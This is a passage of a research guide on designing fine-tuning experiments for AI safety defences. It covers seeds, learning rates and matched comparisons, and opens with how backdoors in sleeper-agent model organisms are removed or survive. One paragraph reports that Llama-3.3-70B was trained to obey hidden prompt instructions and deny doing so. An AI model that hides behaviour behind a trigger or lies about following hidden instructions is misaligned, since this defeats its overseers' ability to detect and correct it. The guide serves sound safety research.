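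Whatever the cause, a removal can look successful or not depending on when the model is tested. A researcher who picks the checkpoint with the fewest hateful replies will pick the misleading low point.

### What removal cost

The replicators tracked MMLU, IFEval and maths scores throughout and describe the losses as fairly substantial. Part of the drop on IFEval came from the pirate speech itself, because a pirate model that has to repeat a phrase word for word may translate it into pirate talk and fail. They suggest the rest came from training on answers written by a different family of models, which often reduces a model's abilities.

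They expect that further training on useful tasks would restore most of the lost ability without bringing back the backdoor. This is their least secure prediction, because training the pirate models to talk normally did bring back the backdoor. Training on maths might not undo the pirate speech, but someone would have to test this.

Whether a behaviour counts as removed also depends on how much lost ability researchers will accept. The later tests on 15 backdoors handled this better by plotting the remaining rate of the behaviour against the remaining maths score. Replacing a random tenth of a model's replies with nonsense would reduce both by a tenth, so a removal method is useful only if it reduces the backdoor rate by a larger fraction than the maths score. On the team's more durable backdoors, pirate training had cut the behaviour by about 25% on average by the time the maths score had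 fallen by 10%.

### Fragile backdoors as test beds

A backdoor can also be too easy to remove. When researchers use a model organism to test remedies, as AXRP's interview with Hubinger describes, removing such a backdoor may only show that almost any training would have worked. In the tests on 15 backdoors, those planted with LoRA were easier to remove than those planted with full fine-tuning, and the gap narrowed as the LoRA rank rose. A study that plants a behaviour with a small adapter may therefore overestimate how well a remedy works.

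Another team trained Llama-3.3-70B to obey instructions hidden in a prompt and to deny it when asked. The model obeyed about 81% of the time and confessed less than 1% of the time. After training meant to make it more honest, it confessed 59% of the time but obeyed the hidden instructions only 8% of the time. The higher confession rate was misleading, because most of the confessions were to something the model hadn't done. Training on just 500 examples of ordinary instruction-following reduced obedience by about the same amount, so the drop wasn't specific to the honesty training.

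### What the replication does and doesn't show about the original

The replicators claim that Anthropic's paper left out removal techniques that would have worked, not that the paper is wrong. They predict that pirate training would stop the backdoor in Anthropic's own models too, but they haven't tested this. They also conclude that building backdoors that survive training is harder than the original paper suggests, and that results from model organisms are surprisingly sensitive to the optimizer, the hyperparameters and the choice of model.

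Several differences between the experiments remain:

- Anthropic used Claude models, and the replicators used Llama.
- Anthropic started from models trained only to be helpful, whereas the Llama models had already had safety training.
- The optimizers may have differed.

If the starting model has already had safety training, a backdoor could be either harder or easier to remove. Such a model has little left to learn from more ordinary safety training, so the updates may be small and leave the backdoor intact. But its normal, harmless replies may also be so well established that they are easier to restore. The replicators tried only one kind of starting model, so their results can't distinguish between these possibilities.

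The replication also covers less than the original, testing the hateful reply but not the insecure code, and supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning or adversarial training. It therefore does not test Anthropic's finding that adversarial training can teach a model to hide its backdoor. It does undermine the broader lessons that many readers drew from the original paper, that distilled reasoning and larger models make a bad behaviour harder to train away.

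### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

Some developers try to build safeguards that survive any later fine-tuning of a released model by other people. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier evaluators overturned published conclusions about two such defences by changing the random seed, training code, schedule or data. The paper tests six defences on four models by training for longer. All 72 defended runs ended more harmful than they began, by 0.022 to 0.520 on a scale from 0 to 1. On one model, at the highest learning rate, the defences made almost no difference by the end. On another, one defence kept harm low throughout, though that model was less capable to begin with. Each run used a single seed, and that defence might still fail in a longer run.

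## Designing a comparison that isolates the intervention

Researchers can prevent many training artifacts by deciding before the first run which settings to vary, how to choose among them, and when in training to compare the arms.

### Sorting the settings

*Deep Learning Tuning Playbook* (Godbole, Dahl and colleagues, 2023) sorts hyperparameters by their role in an experiment. A scientific hyperparameter is the one whose effect the experiment measures. A nuisance hyperparameter isn't under study, but researchers must tune it separately for each arm to compare the arms fairly. A fixed hyperparameter keeps one value throughout, so the conclusion may not hold for other values. The same setting can have different roles in different experiments. The learning rate is a nuisance hyperparameter in a test of a defence, but it was the scientific hyperparameter when *DataRx* compared two learning rates.

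Suppose a team wants to know whether a KL penalty preserves refusals when it fine-tunes an 8-billion-weight chat model on maths problems with LoRA. It might sort the settings like this:

| Setting | Role | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on or off | Scientific | This is the intervention |
| Learning rate, number of steps | Nuisance | The best values probably differ between arms |
| Strength of the penalty | Nuisance | Only the defended arm has it |
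| Batch size, optimizer, LoRA rank and $\alpha$ | Fixed | Tuning them all would cost too much |
| Base model and dataset | Fixed | The result applies to this pair only |
| Safety prompts, judge, sampling temperature | Fixed | Both arms need the same test |

*A scientific approach to improving model performance*, the experiment design chapter of Google's playbook, recommends fixing a nuisance hyperparameter when the resulting caveat is less of a burden than tuning it. Fixing a nuisance hyperparameter is most harmful when it interacts strongly with the scientific hyperparameter. The learning rate interacts with nearly everything, so researchers should rarely fix it.

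Two methods can use the same name for unrelated settings. *Beyond Average Safety* lists a hyperparameter called $\rho$ for four defences, with values of 2, 1, 0.1 and 0.01. Each defence's original paper defined its own $\rho$, so searching one shared range for all four would make no sense.

### Giving every arm an equal tuning budget

A tuning budget is the number of runs that researchers spend looking for good settings, and past optimizer comparisons show how much this search can affect a result. In 2017, Wilson and colleagues reported that Adam was less accurate on new data than plain gradient descent in every task they tried. They had tuned the learning rate and its decay but left Adam's other settings at their defaults. In *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (2019), Choi, Shallue and colleagues reproduced the result on an image classifier with the original code.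 When they also tuned momentum (how long the optimizer remembers past gradients) and Adam's constant $\epsilon$, all four optimizers they tested reached nearly the same error.

In another case, tuning more settings reversed the ranking. When Choi and colleagues tuned only the learning rate, as a 2019 benchmark had, Adam did worse on an image task than momentum, a version of gradient descent that accumulates past gradients. After they tuned all the settings, Adam did better than momentum, which did better than plain gradient descent.

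They could have predicted this order, because Adam can imitate momentum. If $\epsilon$ is much larger than the typical gradient size $\sqrt{\hat v}$, then

$$\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon} \approx \frac{\eta}{\epsilon}\,\hat m$$

which is a momentum update with learning rate $\eta/\epsilon$. Adam with a well-tuned $\epsilon$ should therefore never do worse than momentum. Studies that fixed $\epsilon$ at $10^{-8}$ had excluded the settings that make this true. Fair tuning doesn't always erase a difference, though. On a language-modelling task, tuned Adam needed only 60% as many steps as tuned momentum to reach the same error.

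Choi and colleagues gave each optimizer its own search range and the same number of runs, between 10 and 100 depending on the task. They also checked that the best values weren't at the edges of each range, since a best value at the edge suggests a better one outside. A safety team can do the same. With nine runs per arm, it could try nine learning rates for the baseline, and every combination of three learning rates and three penalty strengths for the defended model.

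Trying many methods is also a form of tuning. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (2020) compared fifteen optimizers on eight problems in more than 50,000 runs and found that none was clearly best. Tuning almost any one optimizer worked about as well as using the same computation to run several at their defaults and picking the best. So a team that compares the best of six versions of its defence with a single baseline run has tuned only the defence.

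Safety papers vary in how much they tune. *Beyond Average Safety* fine-tuned every model for 20 epochs at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and used one set of defence settings for all its experiments. SafeLoRA failed to learn a maths task at the only projection threshold tested, 0.5, but might have learned it at another. *TamperBench* (2026), a collection of safety tests for fine-tuned models, includes a defence called RSN-Tune, which retrains the neurons that respond to harmful requests. The benchmark found little effect at the original paper's learning rate, $5\times10^{-7}$, so it used $2\times10^{-5}$. It might have reported that the defence doesn't work if it had kept the published setting.

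### Choosing settings by task performance

Researchers should choose the run that represents each arm by its performance on held-out examples of the fine-tuning task, never by the safety score under test. A safety-trained model is often at its safest before fine-tuning starts, so picking the run with the lowest attack success rate favours the run that learned least. Google describes the general problem that a very small learning rate can look like a useful regularizer because it impairs training. Vishnubhotla and colleagues likewise argue for anchoring fine-tuning experiments to a capability goal.

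*Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) made the opposite choice in an otherwise careful sweep. It trained six rival defences on six model families, with three configurations per pair, and chose the configuration with the lowest ASR under an attack that disables refusals, averaged over three judges. If the best configuration still had an ASR above 50%, it was run again with twice as many steps. As another check, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed settings for every pair, and none beat the sweep. This rule favours the rivals on safety, which makes a claim to beat them more convincing. But it may also have picked configurations that damaged the models' other abilities, so readers need a capability score for each chosen configuration.

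Defence strength needs separate treatment. At strength zero, most defended arms are identical to the baseline, just as Adam with a large $\epsilon$ is nearly identical to momentum. If researchers choose the strength by task accuracy alone, they will often end up close to zero and conclude that the defence does nothing. They can avoid this in two ways:

- They can choose the strongest setting that costs no more than, say, one point of held-out accuracy. They need to set this allowance before seeing any safety scores.
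- They can treat the strength as a scientific hyperparameter, tune the learning rate at each strength, and plot safety and accuracy for all of them. Google calls a plot of the best run at each value an isolation plot.

The second option takes more work but is more informative. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* varied the weight that balances a safety loss against a task loss. On code, a fairly wide range of weights improved task performance with little loss of safety, while on maths the range was narrow. For some pairs of tasks the good ranges barely overlapped, so a weight copied from a paper about one task may be wrong for another.

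Researchers who need harmful requests to choose a setting should use a different set from the one used to measure the reported ASR. Otherwise the best score is partly luck, as it may have been in the tuning experiments by Kwak and colleagues.

### Comparing at equal steps and at equal task performance

The simplest comparison trains both arms for the same number of updates. It is useful for a developer who plans to add the defence and keep the rest of the recipe the same, and it shows whether the defence slows learning. It can't show whether the defence offers a better trade-off between learning and safety, because the arms may have learned different amounts.

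A comparison with matched endpoints sets a target for held-out performance and measures harm when each arm reaches it. Optimizer researchers have long used such targets. *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training* (2018) counted how many steps each batch size needed to reach a fixed validation error. It retuned the settings for each batch size and repeated the search if no run reached the target.

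In an invented example, the baseline has two saved checkpoints, one with 60% task accuracy and 8% ASR, and a final one with 70% accuracy and 14% ASR. The defended model, trained for the same number of steps, has 65% accuracy and 9% ASR. At equal steps, the defence appears to cut ASR by five points. Interpolating between the baseline's checkpoints gives an ASR of about 11% at 65% accuracy, so the defence lowers ASR by about two points at matched accuracy. To check the interpolation, the team could train the defended model further until it reaches 70% accuracy.

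Researchers should set the target before looking at safety scores. If an arm never reaches it, they should report that and not lower the target. The target task has to be one that the original model does badly, because accuracy on a task it already does well is not very informative, as with SST-2 earlier.

### Defences that only slow training

The most common confound is a defence that protects the model only by making it learn more slowly. The ASR then stays low for the same reason it would at a lower learning rate. A defence can slow learning by adding a safety term that competes with the task gradient, spending some of the steps on safety data, or shrinking the update after Adam computes it. Shrinking only the gradients doesn't slow learning under Adam, because Adam cancels the change in scale.

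Suppose a team fine-tunes a model with and without a defence at two learning rates, and all four models reach the same task accuracy. These ASRs are invented:

| Learning rate | Baseline | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| $1\times10^{-4}$ | 18% | 6% |
| $3\times10^{-5}$ | 7% | 5% |

In the top row alone, the defence appears to cut harm by two thirds. But the baseline at the lower learning rate is almost as safe as the defended model at the higher one, so a developer could get most of the benefit by lowering the learning rate. The remaining gap of two points is too small to interpret on its own. With 520 test requests per model, random variation in the replies gives such a difference a standard error of about 1.5 points, and variation between seeds would add to that.

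The defence in this example would still help a company whose customers choose their own settings, because its ASR hardly depends on the learning rate. This benefit is robustness to bad settings, so the company should compare the defence with a simpler rule, such as capping the learning rate.

In *Antidote*, Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in published defences. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on film reviews mixed with 20% harmful examples, then measured the harmful score, which is the share of replies to 1,000 harmful instructions that a moderation model flagged. Lisa, a defence that alternates between training on safety data and on the user's data, had the lowest average harmful score of the six methods.

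| Training examples | Harmful score, plain | Harmful score, Lisa | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 76.9% | 52.4% | 94.7% | 33.7% |
| 2,000 | 77.8% | 54.0% | 94.3% | 49.5% |
| 3,000 | 80.7% | 64.3% | 94.5% | 91.2% |
| 5,000 | 79.4% | 68.2% | 95.2% | 93.2% |

With 1,000 or 2,000 examples, Lisa looked about 24 points safer than plain fine-tuning, but it hadn't learned to classify reviews. With 3,000 or more, it nearly matched plain fine-tuning on the task, and its safety advantage shrank to between 11 and 16 points. So a good part of the larger gap came from Lisa's failure to learn the task, and the rest may be real protection.

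Huang and colleagues also tested Lisa and three other defences at several learning rates and numbers of epochs. Harm tended to rise with both, and low values often left the models with poor accuracy. They conclude that these defences need low learning rates and few epochs to work, while users' tasks often need more training. They were promoting their own defence, but the pattern agrees with the other evidence on learning rates. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) analyse defences that make released models resist harmful training. They treat these defences as ways of slowing convergence, so how strong such a defence appears depends on the learning rate used to test it.

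### Plotting whole curves

A curve of attack success rate (ASR) over training can reveal a slowdown that a single checkpoint would miss. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* reports the ASR of Llama-3.1-8B at several epochs. DeepAlign, which limits how much fine-tuning changes the opening tokens of a reply, is the best of the four existing defences it compares.

| Training data and method | Epoch 0 | Epoch 5 | Epoch 10 | Epoch 20 |
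|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, plain fine-tuning | 1.5% | 7.6% | 9.4% | 14.5% |
| Maths, DeepAlign | 1.5% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 7.3% |
| Code, plain fine-tuning | 1.5% | 28.5% | 36.4% | 45.0% |
| Code, DeepAlign | 1.5% | 10.8% | 16.0% | 25.0% |

On maths, the defended model was about as harmful after 20 epochs as the undefended model was after five, and the result on code is similar. These results could mean that the defence makes all training about four times slower, including learning the task, or that it slows only the loss of refusals, which is what developers want.

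Plotting ASR against task accuracy, with one point per saved checkpoint, separates these explanations. If the defended and undefended points lie along the same line, the defence only moves the model back along it, as stopping training early would. If the defended points lie below the undefended line, the defended model is safer at the same accuracy. The plot needs no extra training, but it needs a safety test at every checkpoint, and the checkpoints should cover the same range of accuracy in both arms.

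Google also recommends looking at the training curves of the best runs before trusting a summary number. If accuracy is still rising when training stops, the comparison partly measures which arm needed more time. If scores fluctuate late in training, each arm's result depends on which step it stopped at. Decaying the learning rate towards zero usually reduces this problem.

### Seeds and sampling temperature

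Fraser and colleagues made the most direct measurement of how much safety scores vary when nothing important changes. Their runs on two base models and two datasets produced 100 checkpoints, and control runs on one model's own answers added 50. The most extreme case was the nine-point gap, described earlier, between two seeds of one recipe.

They also varied the sampling temperature, which sets how randomly a model picks its next token. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, so repeated tests of one model should give nearly the same score. At 0.7, scores varied across five tests of the same model, and they varied more after fine-tuning than before. The fine-tuned Llama models were more harmful on average at 0.7 than at 0, while Mistral's average didn't change noticeably. Because the results from different seeds overlapped, a team with one Llama run per temperature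 could have concluded that the models were less harmful at 0.7.

Training noise and sampling noise call for different kinds of repetition. Let $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ be the standard deviation between training seeds and $\sigma_{\text{sample}}$ the standard deviation between repeated tests of one model. With $n$ trained models and $k$ tests of each, the standard error of an arm's average ASR is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{train}}^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{sample}}^2}{nk}}$$

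If $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ is 3 points and $\sigma_{\text{sample}}$ is 2, testing one model five times gives a standard error of 3.1 points, while testing five models trained with different seeds once each gives 1.6. Training more seeds is usually a better use of resources because repeated testing can't reduce the noise from training.

An invented comparison shows how to use them. Each arm has five seeds:

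| Seed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline ASR (%) | 6 | 9 | 14 | 7 | 11 | 9.4 |
| Treated ASR (%) | 9 | 5 | 12 | 4 | 8 | 7.6 |

The averages differ by 1.8 points. The variance between seeds, $s^2$, happens to be 10.3 in both arms, so the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{10.3}{5}+\frac{10.3}{5}} \approx 2.0$$

The difference is smaller than its standard error, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −2.9 to 6.5 points, so the treatment could have raised ASR a little or lowered it substantially. A team that ran only one seed would have reported that the treatment causes harm (seed 1) or that it works (seed 2).

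If each seed gives both arms the same data order and the same starting adapter, the team can analyse the five differences within pairs: −3, 4, 2, 3 and 3. The average is still 1.8, but the standard error falls to about 1.2 because pairing removes the variation that the two arms share. The interval becomes −1.6 to 5.2, which still includes zero. Pairing takes little extra effort and is worth planning for, but it helps only if the seed affects both arms in a similar way.

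As a rough rule, each arm needs about $16\,s^2/d^2$ seeds for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $d$ points. With $s^2=10.3$, a difference of 5 points takes about seven seeds, and a difference of 1.8 points takes about 50. Adding test prompts doesn't reduce these numbers much. Testing five models on 440 prompts each gives 2,200 replies, but they come from only five independent training runs.

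Tuning adds another source of randomness. Google distinguishes trial variance, the variation between runs that differ only in their seed, from study variance, which arises because a repeated search might pick different settings. The best run in a search probably also had a favourable seed, so a team should retrain with the same settings and new seeds, and leave the original run out of the reported average.

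### A plan for a small budget

Many researchers object that such a comparison costs too much. Two arms, five learning rates and five seeds require 50 training runs for one model and dataset. Fraser and colleagues paid OpenAI $37.95 to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on Dolly once, so 50 such runs would cost about $1,900, and much more with a larger model.

A smaller plan can still rule out the main artifacts. For one model, one dataset and a defence at its published strength, a team could:

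1. Train both arms at three learning rates, each about three times the last, with one seed and five saved checkpoints per run. This takes six runs.
2. Choose each arm's learning rate by held-out task loss. If the best value is at the edge of the range, try one more beyond it, which adds at most two runs.
3. Train each arm's chosen setting again with three new seeds, which takes six runs.
4. Test every checkpoint for safety, task accuracy and coherence, and compare the arms at equal steps and at equal accuracy.

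The total is 12 to 14 runs. With three seeds per arm and the same variation as in the invented example, the confidence interval would extend about seven points on either side of the measured difference. That is precise enough to confirm a large effect but not to rank two good defences.

If the team can do only one run beyond the usual pair, it should train the baseline at a third of the learning rate. That run tests directly for the most common confound. In the invented example with two learning rates, it would have shown that lowering the learning rate alone gives most of the defence's advantage.

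Asking fewer questions also helps. Fraser and colleagues urge reviewers to weigh single runs on five models against five runs on one model, since only the repeated runs give an estimate of uncertainty. A team that needs to make a claim about many models should save its repeated runs for the comparison the claim depends on.

Without a sweep or repeated seeds, researchers can report only what happened in their runs, such as "at this learning rate and number of steps, the defended model answered fewer harmful requests". They can't say that the defence protects models in general, or that it beats a rival that they ran at default settings. Similarly, "we found no effect at these settings" is a much weaker claim than "the defence has no effect". Very large differences can rule out seed noise even without repeated seeds. *Learning to Stay Safe* reports that a KL penalty lowered ASR from 96.9% to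 3.7%, and variation between seeds can't plausibly explain a drop that large. The drop could still come from the model failing to learn the fine-tuning task, so even a result this large should be reported with a task score.

### Suspicious results and the cheapest checks

The table lists common warning signs. Several checks use only saved checkpoints, logs or replies, so they are worth trying before training anything new.

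| Suspicious result | Likely artifact | Cheapest check |
|---|---|---|
| The defended model is safer but worse at the task | It learned less | Compare it with an earlier baseline checkpoint of equal accuracy |
| The defence helps a lot at a high learning rate and little at a low one | It only slows training | Run the baseline at a third of the learning rate |
| ASR rises sharply after training on one-word answers | The model broke and the judge misread its replies | Read 20 of the replies |
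| The larger dataset does more harm | It got more updates | Compare checkpoints after equal numbers of steps |
| LoRA looks much safer than full fine-tuning | The LoRA arm learned less | Compare held-out loss |
| Fine-tuning has no effect on safety | The run was too short or too gentle | Check task accuracy and the logged learning rate |
| Behaviour changes suddenly | The scoring threshold or the schedule made the jump | Replot the average score with the epoch boundaries marked |
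| A few examples repair the model | The repair data differ in length or style | Compare answer lengths, then repeat with matched data |
| A backdoor survives safety training | The removal run was too gentle | Repeat it at three times the learning rate |
| A backdoor disappears | Training only suppressed it | Train briefly on ordinary data and test again |
| Two arms differ by a few points | Seed noise | Train the baseline again with another seed |
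| The new method beats every rival | The rivals ran at default settings | Tune the strongest rival with an equal number of runs |
| The best setting is the highest or lowest tried | The search range was too narrow | Add one run beyond the edge |
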